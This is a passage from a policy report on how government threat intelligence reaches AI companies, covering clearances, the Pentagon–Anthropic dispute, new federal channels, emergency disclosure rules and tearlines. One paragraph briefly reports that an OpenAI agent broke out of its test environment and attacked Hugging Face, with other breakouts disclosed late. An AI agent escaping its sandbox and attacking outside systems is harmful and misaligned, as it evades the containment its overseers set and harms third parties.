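Classified access is probably most useful when a warning concerns a specific detail at one company, such as an account name. For a broad threat, where the advice is to fix known weaknesses and watch for intruders, a public warning reaches more people and lets them discuss it with each other.

### Favoured companies and divided loyalties

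Classified briefings favour large companies, which can spare people to attend and can wait for their clearances. Small firms often can't use even simpler help. More than 3,000 energy companies were eligible for a Department of Energy programme that detects malicious activity on their networks, but GAO found only 68 participants in June 2022, about 2%. An industry representative blamed a lack of funding at smaller companies. In AI, a start-up that runs other companies' models could be as attractive to hackers as the models' developers.

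When few clearances are available, officials can reasonably start with staff at the largest developers, because those companies hold the most dangerous models. But this gives those developers an advantage if they learn about threats to the whole industry months before their competitors do. An industry body could employ a few cleared analysts on behalf of smaller companies, which would spread the cost and the benefit. The analysts would face the same limits as cleared company staff on what they could pass on.

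Liaison staff also have two sets of obligations. A witness told Canadian members of parliament that people from competing companies work alongside officials on neutral ground at the NCSC (openparliament.ca). The NCSC has employers keep paying their secondees so that the secondees stay independent. This makes clear who the secondees work for, but not what they should do if they learn that a rival's model has leaked. Written rules can forbid commercial use of such news, and officials can ask a secondee to leave the room before discussing a rival.

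A harder conflict arises when the government and the company want different things. In the invented case, the agency might prefer to leave the stolen login working for a few days to watch what the group does with it, while the company would want to disable it at once. A head of security who hopes for more briefings might agree to wait, and could not ask the board whether it accepted the risk. The company should settle this beforehand, for example by forbidding any cleared employee to leave a known weakness open without the consent of a second cleared executive.

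Secrecy also weakens a board's control over the company. Directors may have to approve an expensive shutdown without knowing the reason, and may be unable to tell later whether it was a good decision. The best remedy is to clear one director, if the government will sponsor one. Otherwise, the head of security can at least tell the board how much the proposed measures would cost, how long they would last and, if officials permit it, that a government warning prompted them. The board already relies on experts whose work it can't check, but it can usually hire another for a second opinion.

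### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A company that relies on classified warnings could also lose access to them if the government turns against it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute serious enough to test this concern.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

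On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal letter that followed was narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

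Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also found that the designation broke the law Hegseth had relied on. The evidence included an email that a Pentagon under secretary sent the day after the Pentagon completed the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The administration was divided. A week after the ruling, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

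On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and keeping it out of defence work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Judge Lin's ruling was still in effect on the day of the appeals court's decision. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November (Krumins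 and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

None of this shows that Anthropic lost any clearances or briefings. The consequences Judge Lin describes are cancelled contracts, blocked software and stop-work orders. Some security contacts continued. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about its Mythos model before making it available outside the company in April, and stayed in frequent contact with them afterwards. That same month, it gave House committee staff the classified briefing on cyber threats. But Judge Lin had suspended the government's measures on March 26, so these contacts are weak evidence of how officials would have behaved without a court order.

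The dispute still makes the objection more persuasive. Anthropic needed 18 months to earn its facility clearance, while the Pentagon issued a formal designation four days after Hegseth's announcement. DHS, which runs the clearance programme for critical infrastructure, was among the departments that moved to block their staff from using Anthropic's tools. Employees who hold clearances because of a defence contract may also lose the justification for their access if the contract ends.

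A company might also find the loss of a clearance harder to fight than a designation. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges seldom second-guess the government's decisions about who gets one. A company could have even less recourse if an official stopped calling with warnings, because it might never learn that there had been one.

Officials have a strong reason to keep warning a company they dislike, since a foreign rival with stolen weights would endanger the country no matter who trained the model. The talks about Mythos suggest that some officials can keep a contract dispute separate from a shared threat. An AI company can lower the risk of losing warnings by finding a sponsor that does not buy its models and by getting to know officials at more than one agency. It should also be able to detect intruders well enough to manage without the briefings.

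## Which channels connect AI companies to government threat intelligence now?

AI companies in the United States can exchange information with the government through several channels, some of them only months old. Most carry either news of software flaws or reports from companies to officials. No known arrangement from 2026 requires an agency to warn a company about an attack. In the invented case, an official who learned of the stolen login would probably still have to phone the company.

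| Channel | What flows, and which way | Classified? | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Software flaws and fixes, both ways | No provision for it | Can speed up patches |
| Federal testing of new models | Models to the government, some results back | Partly | No set procedure |
| Super Intelligence Force | Mostly advice to the White House | Not publicly known | No known operational role |
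| Sharing under the 2015 information-sharing act | Signs of cyberattacks, in every direction | Sometimes | Allows immediate sharing |
| Frontier Model Forum | Threats and model weaknesses, between companies | No | Members can alert each other |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models to the testers, weaknesses back | Findings usually not | Not a warning service |

### Gold Eagle and the testing of new models

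The newest AI models can find security flaws across large amounts of software, and US officials worry that attackers will use these models against banks, hospitals and power networks. The Trump administration responded by launching a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administration launched Gold Eagle Initiative*. The Treasury, DHS and the Pentagon run it, as Gold reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

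AI developers and companies that provide essential services use the coordination group to share flaws they have found, so that they don't all work on the same ones. Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, said that developers of open-source models were included, but did not say which companies had joined, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

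President Trump ordered the clearinghouse on June 2 in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, Gold Eagle coordinates the search for flaws, checks that they are real, and helps prioritise and distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily. The order required the Treasury to consult CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

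Because the NSA is involved, Gold Eagle might be able to pass on some intelligence without revealing its source. Suppose the NSA learns from intercepted messages that a group plans to break into an AI company through an unknown flaw in its remote-access software. The agency could report the flaw without saying how it found out, and the company would receive the patch along with the software's other users. The group would have little reason to suspect that anyone was reading its messages. But the group might strike before the patch was ready, or the NSA might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it for its own spying. The US government has a formal process for deciding when to keep such flaws secret.

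Gold Eagle would not help with the stolen login. Software that admits someone with a valid login is working as intended, so there is nothing to patch.

The June order also provides for some classified information to reach AI developers. Trump told the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model had crossed a threshold without learning exactly where the threshold was.

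These assessments could help an executive decide whether to delay a release. But they cover only hacking and, like a company's own tests, can't reveal who is waiting to use the model. The order also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a company couldn't use it to sue an agency for withholding a warning.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI's security risks led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure organisations and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

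Clayton runs the office that writes the rules on passing intelligence to new recipients, and so is well placed to help with warnings. So far, though, the task force has mostly gathered advice. It adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day window that ends in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

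At a meeting on November 12, members of Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. They also considered how to encourage infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Both topics mainly concern information that companies share with others, rather than intelligence that companies receive from spy agencies.

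The government can't warn one company about a danger that another has not yet reported. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

CISA has had no visible place in the task force. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. That seems right for power and water companies, which have worked with CISA for years. CISA's absence matters less for the stolen login, because the intelligence would come from an agency such as the NSA. CISA is involved in other AI work. In August its acting director, Nick Andersen, praised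 Gold Eagle as a way to unify the reporting of flaws that AI finds, according to Kapko.

CISA has lost about a third of its workforce under Trump and reduced its help to infrastructure operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). Adding the agency to the task force would not restore that capacity. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, a security executive at the software company Palantir, to lead it. The nomination is part of a wider turnover in the government's top cybersecurity posts, described in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026). Turnover hinders warnings because the official a company's security chief knew may have left.

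AI companies also lack a lead agency. The government assigns one to each recognised sector of critical infrastructure, such as energy or water, but in August 2026 AI was not yet a sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report from that month that urged the government to make AI a sector and put CISA in charge. Recognition would give the industry access to federal services and tools. It would also make it clearer whom an AI company should call, though CISA has lost a third of its staff and might be slow to respond.

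The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed with Trump on September 29, does not appear to fill the gap either. Press reports describe internal controls, audits and board oversight, but mention no government promise to warn companies. On December 3 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Better internal controls may help a company notice an intruder by itself, but an auditor can't tell it what a foreign hacking group is saying in private.

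### The 2015 information-sharing act

The main law on exchanging cyber threat information, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, mostly removes legal risks for companies. It protects a company from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when the company shares indicators of an attack with the government or another company. It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules, as Reuters noted. In return, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

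The act also required four senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, to write procedures for promptly sharing classified indicators with company staff who hold clearances, and for sharing more widely those that officials could declassify. Agencies may not require a company to share its own indicators in exchange for warnings. But the act does not give anyone a clearance or require officials to release a particular report, so the head of security in the invented case could still receive no warning.

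The stolen login would probably count as an indicator under the act, since it is a way past a security control. Other AI threats fit less well. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add terms for newer problems such as distillation. Someone who uses a paid account to ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen may not be attacking any computer, so the act may not cover a company that warns its rivals about that person.

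The act is due to expire on December 11, 2026, a date set by a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). It first lapsed when its original ten-year term ended in late September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods through such bills. It has also lapsed a second time, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

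A longer renewal has support in both parties. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for an extension to 2035, but by early October 2026 the full House had not voted on it. In the Senate, Gary Peters, a Democrat, has introduced two bipartisan bills with the same end date. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked them. Paul wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Peters accuses Paul of confusing the act with the agency that shares its initials, which Paul has criticised for trying to influence online moderation.

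In November, a coalition of 35 business groups renewed their push for Congress to extend the protections, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*. They want to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Another temporary extension looks more likely. By the end of November, Congress had not agreed on funding beyond December 11, and senators expected a stopgap measure lasting until February or March, as Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. If that measure also extends the act, as earlier ones did, the protections will come up for renewal again within months.

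A lapse would probably not stop an agency from warning an AI company, because agencies also share secrets under presidential orders, such as Obama's order of 2010. The lapse would matter more after the warning, when the company might find traces of the hackers in its records and want to send this evidence to a cloud provider and two competitors that same night. Its lawyers can approve this quickly while the act is in force, but without it they may want to spend a day checking privacy and antitrust law, which would give the hackers more time.

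The damage so far seems modest. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the act's original term ended. The uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more, which matters because many AI companies are young and have no settled habit of sharing. Daniel also reported fewer alerts from CISA and blamed lower staffing and funding, which a permanent law would not fix.

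### What companies and testers tell each other

AI companies can also warn each other without the government's help. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models, and capabilities that could endanger the public.

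This is most useful when one company has seen an attack that others can expect. If a group finds a new way past one model's safeguards, the developer can describe it to competitors before they face it. Outsiders can't easily judge how often this happens, since the companies have good reasons to keep the details private. The forum also doesn't exempt companies from secrecy rules, and a smaller company outside it might not hear even an unclassified warning.

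Government testers pass on information more freely. The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before release, and reports weaknesses to the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described fixing problems the institute found. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does similar work. In September 2025 OpenAI said the center had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer, and that the company had fixed them within one business day of receiving the report.

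That is about the speed the stolen login would require. No source was at risk, because the testers had found the flaws themselves by attacking the product with the company's consent, so they could tell the engineers everything. An intelligence agency with an intercepted message can't do that. The success of testing therefore doesn't show that the same people could deliver secret warnings as easily, although the contacts they have built up would certainly help.

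### The case for a fusion centre

In July 2026 Hersman proposed an AI threat fusion centre, where officials and AI companies would combine what they know about threats. She started from the June dispute over Anthropic's models, comparing its improvised handling to a "pickup game". She is now less worried about cyber threats than about other misuse of AI, because knowledge of how hostile groups attempt it stays "behind highly classified walls".

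Hersman's best example is biology. Cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and companies already have ways to share unclassified information about them. Biological misuse is rare, the evidence is often highly sensitive, and she finds no established way for government and industry to exchange it. The models are also improving. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark in which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though she acknowledges that it measured knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon.

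In a second hypothetical case, an intelligence service learns that a foreign weapons programme is stuck on one step in growing a virus and has opened accounts with an AI company, through a front business, to get help. Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, and this case involves none. The June order's tests measure hacking ability. The 2015 act may not apply, because the programme is using ordinary accounts, not attacking a computer. The task force's report will assess biosecurity risks but will not provide a way to warn anyone. The service could still call the company, if it knew whom to call and could release the name of the front business. Hersman seems right that nobody has built a regular channel for this.

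The argument is weaker for cyber threats. The NSA set up its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center to share threat intelligence with defence contractors, and added an AI Security Center in 2023. The Department of Energy's pilot, described above, already had government and company analysts working together. Expanding one of these might be faster than founding a new organisation, which would need premises, staff and a legal basis before it could warn anyone. Hersman mentions a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to designate a "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks. Officials could give that role to an existing body. CSET and another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, have also called for more sharing with AI companies.

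After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American states set up dozens of "fusion centres", with federal help, to combine intelligence on terrorism. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee found that they had produced little useful intelligence on terrorism, and that some of their reports were late or of poor quality. An AI fusion centre would deal with a few companies and a narrower set of dangers than those centres, which covered every kind of local threat. Still, their record is a reason to judge a new centre by the warnings it delivers rather than by how many organisations join.

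A centre would also face the obstacles that already slow warnings, such as the wait for clearances and agencies' power to withhold reports. Lack of trust is another. Hersman describes the government's treatment of Anthropic as seemingly punitive and says trust is low, which she takes as a reason to build closer ties. But a company might reasonably hesitate to tell a government centre about its model's most dangerous abilities if officials could use the information to shut the model down.

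A centre could settle the practical questions before an emergency. Its staff could agree on whom to call at each company, keep a few people cleared and ready, and practise turning a secret report into an instruction that engineers can follow. They could start with biology, where the gap is widest, and rely on the NSA and others for cyber threats. This would require perhaps a few dozen people and some trust on both sides, which would be harder to get than the staff.

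## How can a government warn a company where nobody is cleared?

A government can warn a company that has no cleared staff in three main ways. It can disclose the secret under an emergency rule, write a version of the warning that leaves out the secret parts, or load the secret details into machines that defend the company without showing those details to its employees. For the stolen login, emergency disclosure is probably the only method that is both quick and precise enough, but it is uncertain whether the rule covers that case.

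Many companies probably have no cleared staff. According to the DHS inspector general's audit *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), CISA had 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector in 2024, including 396 granted that year. These clearances have to cover every critical sector, so there are few for any one sector.

### Emergency release

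The emergency rule, section 2001.52 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Safeguarding*), allows the head of an agency, or anyone the head designates, to give classified information to people who would not normally be eligible for it. The rule applies only in an emergency involving "an imminent threat to life" or when the disclosure is "in defense of the homeland".

Suppose a designated official decides at 11 p.m. that the rule covers the stolen login. The official must disclose the absolute minimum to as few people as possible. An engineer at the company may need only the account name, the servers it can access and an instruction to disable it tonight, so the official can leave out the intercepted message.

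The official should use the fastest and most secure government channel available, but may use other means when time is short, presumably including an ordinary phone call. The official must tell the engineer exactly what is classified and how to protect it, explain the duty not to disclose it, and obtain a signed nondisclosure agreement. Any document must stay with a federal body in all but the most extraordinary circumstances. The information remains classified after the disclosure, so the engineer can't explain the night's work to colleagues.

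The official must then notify the agency that produced the intelligence. The official should do so within 72 hours or as soon as the emergency permits, and no later than 30 days after the release. The notice describes what the official disclosed, to whom, how and why. It also explains how the recipients are protecting the information and what briefing they received, and includes copies of the signed agreements.

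The rule therefore requires only notice after the disclosure. An FBI official who holds an NSA report could warn the company without the NSA's permission and tell the NSA later. If the report is under originator control, the ODNI guidance described earlier allows this only when an answer is needed in under eight hours.

DHS's own version of the rule is in some ways more practical. *Emergency release of classified information*, FindLaw's copy of the DHS regulation, lets an official who has to speak immediately collect the signature after the emergency. The final deadline for notifying the originating agency is seven days instead of 30. But only certain DHS employees have the power to disclose, and they can't delegate it. If none of them can be reached at night, a duty officer who knows about the login can't lawfully tell the company.

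An advantage of emergency release over clearances is that the official can choose whoever runs the storage servers, instead of someone who applied for a clearance eight months ago. The rule also does not mention citizenship, though release to foreigners raises further problems. The official should probably tell the head of security as well, because if an engineer disables an important account and refuses to say why, a colleague may switch it back on.

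### Does the theft of model weights count as an emergency?

The rule does not define either of its triggers. Stealing a model's weights doesn't kill anyone by itself, so whether there is an imminent threat to life depends on what the thieves plan to do and how soon. An official would have a strong case if the hacking group worked for a weapons programme that needed the model to finish a pathogen within days, but a very weak one if the thief were a rival company that only wanted to save on training costs.

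Most real warnings would fall between these. For example, the agency might learn that hackers working for a foreign government are about to steal a powerful model, but not know what that government wants it for. An official could argue that the threat is imminent because the theft is imminent and nobody can take the weights back afterwards. That argument fits the rule's purpose quite well but stretches its wording, since any deaths might be months away or never happen.

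"In defense of the homeland" seems a better fit. A model that can find security flaws in power networks could help a foreign state attack the country, so keeping it away from that state's hackers looks like defence. The main objection is that foreign states steal American technology all the time, and if every such theft counted, the exception would cover a large share of all intelligence on hacking. An official could answer this by applying the exception only to the most dangerous models, perhaps the "covered frontier models" that the NSA's director identifies under the June 2026 order.

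Some evidence suggests that agencies treat theft as less serious than violence. US intelligence agencies have a duty to warn people of threats to their lives. *Unveiling Public Safety* (Pfaff and Ripley, 2024), a paper from the agencies' own university, mentions a proposal to extend this duty to cyberattacks and intellectual property theft, which implies that the duty does not already cover them.

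The official also has an incentive to stay silent. An official who discloses a secret without good grounds may be investigated, but one who waits for a lawyer's opinion probably won't be, even if the hackers take the weights in the meantime. Agencies could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which models and which thieves would justify a disclosure, and a page of written guidance might be enough.

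### One-day read-ins for banks

The FBI has briefed uncleared company staff on a large scale before. Starting in 2012, attackers repeatedly flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic, which sometimes stopped customers from banking online. In April 2013 the FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of bank executives and security officers, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Carrier Management (2013). The bank staff went to more than 40 FBI field offices and joined a classified video conference about "who was behind the keyboards". Their clearances lasted one day, according to *FBI Briefs Bank Executives On DDoS Attack Campaign* (Schwartz, 2013). An FBI official later told senators that the executives came from 40 banks, according to American Banker's *FBI Gave 40 Bankers Classified Cyberattack Briefings*.

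This shows that the ordinary wait for a clearance is partly the government's choice, because it can make people eligible for a single briefing much faster than it can vet them for a career. The bankers could also visit a nearby field office instead of travelling to Washington. The same arrangement would suit AI companies in San Francisco, where the FBI has an office.

The briefing came only after the attacks had been going on for most of a year, though, and the FBI official responsible, Richard McFeely, admitted that the bureau had been "terrible" at keeping victims informed in the past. It also isn't clear how much the secret part helped. Banks had already spent millions of dollars on defences and still couldn't fully block the attacks. Engineers trying to stop a flood of traffic mainly need to know which computers it is coming from, and the government was already sharing that information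 far more widely. DHS and the FBI had reportedly given details of 130,000 network addresses to officials in 129 other countries, which suggests that the addresses were not the sensitive part.

Knowing who was responsible could still have helped an executive. American officials had alleged that the group claiming the attacks was a front for Iran. Criminals might move on to easier targets, but a bank that believes a foreign state is attacking it might expect the attacks to continue and budget for years of defence.

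The intelligence agencies did something similar in 2018 for state election officials, many of whom were still waiting for clearances. Officials from all 50 states were due to attend briefings in Washington on threats to elections. Those without clearances received what a spokesperson called a "one-time limited read-in", according to CyberScoop's *ODNI holds classified briefings on election security for all 50 states*. The briefings coincided with conferences the officials were already attending. One-time read-ins therefore seem to work well for a danger that will last for weeks, such as a foreign state's campaign against several AI companies, but they are less suited to an immediate danger, such as a password that somebody may use that night.

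### Tearlines

A tearline is a part of an intelligence report that gives its substance without revealing sources and methods. The name comes from the idea of tearing that part off the page and passing it on. In the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, Congress told the President to issue guidelines for sharing information in its "most shareable form", and gave tearlines as an example (Aftergood, 2012, *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents*).

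The current method comes from Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, which the Director of National Intelligence signed in September 2012. Under the directive, reports that contain threat information should generally have a tearline from the start, even those under originator control, which would otherwise be the hardest to pass on. Some products are exempt, including the President's daily brief, National Intelligence Estimates and especially sensitive series of reports.

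A tearline can still be classified. Its writer has to loosen the restrictions on the report, but has to lower the classification only "when possible". A Top Secret report may therefore have a Secret tearline, which is no use to a company where nobody is cleared.

Writers may leave out anything that identifies a source or describes an operation. They may also leave out information about counterintelligence or covert action, material that a foreign government supplied under restrictions or that came from a sensitive foreign partner, and anything a court has ordered them to withhold. An agency head can exempt other information if the Director of National Intelligence agrees first.

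They may also leave out Sensitive Compartmented Information, an exception that could matter most for the stolen login. The whole warning comes from an intercepted message in that category, so in principle the writer could omit all of it. But the directive also requires an unclassified tearline for raw threat reports, which analysts have not yet evaluated, if they identify a specific American person, target, location or method of attack. A report that hackers hold a login for a named American company should meet that test. An agency could therefore cite the requirement to justify warning the company, or the exception to justify not doing so.

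If a report has no suitable tearline, another intelligence agency can ask for one. A routine request generally gets an answer within seven calendar days, and an urgent one within 24 hours, or sooner if the requester sets a shorter deadline. An urgent request must concern an imminent or immediate threat to Americans or to the United States, including its critical infrastructure. Unlike the emergency rule, this test explicitly includes critical infrastructure, so an imminent threat to a power network would clearly meet it even if nobody's life were at risk.

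An agency that refuses has to give a reason. The other agency can appeal to the refusing agency's head, and the agency heads can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence. The directive sets no deadline for these appeals. It gives the company no right to appeal, and the company probably wouldn't know there was anything to appeal.

### What an engineer loses

Here is an invented report on the stolen login:

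> TOP SECRET. On Saturday a member of the group sent a colleague the password for the account "backup-admin-4" at the company. The account gives access to the servers that hold the weights of the newest model. The sender took the password from a contractor's home laptop, which the group still controls. The colleague plans to start copying on Monday night from a rented server at a known address. We read both messages in the group's private chat.

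And here is a possible tearline:

> UNCLASSIFIED. A foreign hacking group has obtained a valid login for storage systems at the company and may try to steal data in the next few days. The source is potentially credible. The company should replace administrators' passwords and review recent access to these systems.

"Potentially credible" is one of the directive's standard labels. It means the agency has some basis for believing the source. If the agency had too little information to judge, it would use "undetermined".

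| In the secret report | In the tearline | What the engineer loses |
|---|---|---|
| The account name | "A valid login" | Has to replace every administrator's password instead of one |
| The contractor's laptop | Nothing | Doesn't know how the password leaked |
| Monday night | "The next few days" | May start too late, or keep people on watch for longer than necessary |
| The rented server's address | Nothing | Can't block it or search old records for it |
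| The newest model's weights | "Data" | May not think of isolating the weights |
| The intercepted chat | "Potentially credible" | Can't tell whether the warning justifies an expensive shutdown |

The most harmful omission from the warning is probably the laptop. The engineer replaces all the passwords on Sunday, but the contractor types the new one into the same laptop on Monday morning, and the group has a working login again by lunchtime. The company is no safer, even though it went to some trouble to follow the advice.

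A better-written tearline could avoid this without revealing much more. It could advise the company to check the devices that contractors use to manage its systems, which is standard advice after a password leaks. It could also list 20 accounts, including the stolen one. The engineers would then replace 20 passwords instead of several hundred, and the hackers would find it harder to work out which account had prompted the warning. The directive lets the agency requesting a tearline propose such wording, but the agency that produced the report has to approve it. Someone who understands the company's systems should see the draft if possible, because an intelligence officer might not realise that the laptop matters more than the group's name.

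A warning can reveal too much. Pfaff and Ripley strongly favour releasing more intelligence to companies, but they cite former officials' warning that opponents can sometimes trace a disclosure to its source and then feed false information into it. Pfaff and Ripley suggest releasing an agency's main judgments without the raw reports behind them. That works well for an executive deciding whether to delay a launch, but it helps an engineer much less, because the judgment is only that the company is in danger and the account name is in the raw report.

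For broad threats, agencies can publish a lot of usable detail. NSA (2024) counted 43 public cybersecurity reports in fiscal year 2024. Some of the best known concern Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that entered American infrastructure networks and avoided detection by blending in with normal activity. The NSA and its partners described the group's targets and behaviour, and told defenders where to look. But companies had helped to identify the group, so the agencies were not relying only on secret sources. The advice also applied to thousands of organisations, so a victim's response revealed little. A warning about one password at one company has neither of these advantages.

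### Secret indicators in machines

A machine can do some defensive work, such as blocking addresses on a secret list, without anyone at the company seeing the list. The United States has tried this in two ways. One gives the secrets to companies that provide internet services, and the other sends companies' data to analysts who are cleared to see the secrets.

The first grew out of a Pentagon pilot for defence contractors. Internet carriers used the NSA's "signatures" (fingerprints of malicious code) to protect the contractors' networks. A Carnegie Mellon University study for the Pentagon found that carriers could be trusted with the material and that the government didn't have to monitor private networks itself. But the early signatures were "stale when deployed", and many stopped nothing the contractors couldn't have blocked themselves, according to Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort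 is mixed, study finds*.

In February 2013 President Obama told DHS to extend the scheme, by then called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, to all 16 sectors of critical infrastructure. Intelligence agencies and other government bodies supplied indicators to DHS, whose analysts checked them for usefulness and for private information. DHS then sent them over a classified connection to approved internet and security companies, which had cleared staff and secure premises. Those companies used the indicators to protect their customers, who needed no clearances.

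CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021) describes the three services available by 2021. The first blocked customers' computers from reaching malicious websites, and the second filtered out dangerous emails. The third looked for suspicious patterns in network traffic and alerted the customer to them. Any American organisation, including an AI company, could sign up through AT&T, Lumen or Viasat.

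The early results were disappointing. DHS OIG's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) found that 40 organisations were taking part, and that those receiving services came from only three of the 16 sectors. Only two service providers were operating, and DHS had not added any since taking over the scheme. Vetting a new one could take eight months. DHS sent out 50 to 60 indicators three times a week, and staff had to review them all by hand. One provider told the auditors that most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere.

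That last complaint is the most serious, though it comes from a single provider. A system for handling secrets is expensive, and it is of little use if most of what it carries is public. At the rate the auditors found, the scheme would have sent fewer than 10,000 indicators a year. CISA's free unclassified feed carried more than 10 million in 2024, even though its number of users had fallen by 65% since 2020. The scheme could therefore justify its cost only through the few indicators that nobody else had.

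CISA's description of the programme, *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, is now in an archive of material that may be out of date, so the programme may no longer exist. An AI company that wanted this kind of protection would have to ask the providers whether they still offer it.

The second version, the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), protects energy companies and is still running. Participants pay a fee, install devices that collect data from their networks, and keep ownership of that data. Analysts search the data for known hackers and new patterns, help participants interpret the findings, and exchange information with the Energy Department, according to the *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) from E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. Ball (2025) testified to Congress that a national laboratory's analysis gives the programme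 "government-informed" intelligence, and that its participants serve over 90% of US electricity customers.

In CRISP, the companies send their data to the government, so secret information can stay there. This protects the source better than spreading a secret list among service providers. When the analysts find something important, they can decide how much to tell the company. But if the match depends on a secret, somebody still has to write a tearline or authorise an emergency release. Ball's figure measures how many people the participating utilities serve, not how many attacks the programme has stopped, so it is better evidence that large utilities are willing to join than that the warnings work.

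Neither scheme would help much with the stolen login. A service provider that watches traffic entering the company's network could look for the hackers' rented server, but the hackers can rent another in minutes. The login would usually travel over an encrypted connection, so the provider couldn't read the account name. Checking each login against the secret list would require a machine inside the company.

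Such a machine could reject the stolen password the first time anyone tried it, and the hackers might assume the password had expired. But the company would have to let the government block the company's administrators without explanation. Its engineers could also work out what was on the list by testing account names one at a time. Some AI companies might accept such an arrangement to protect their most valuable weights, though it would take a lot of trust and probably months of work.

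### Comparing two lists without showing them

An agency often has a list of addresses or accounts that hackers use but doesn't know which companies the hackers have targeted. It could find out by comparing the list with every company's records, but it doesn't want to reveal the list, and the companies don't want to hand over their records.

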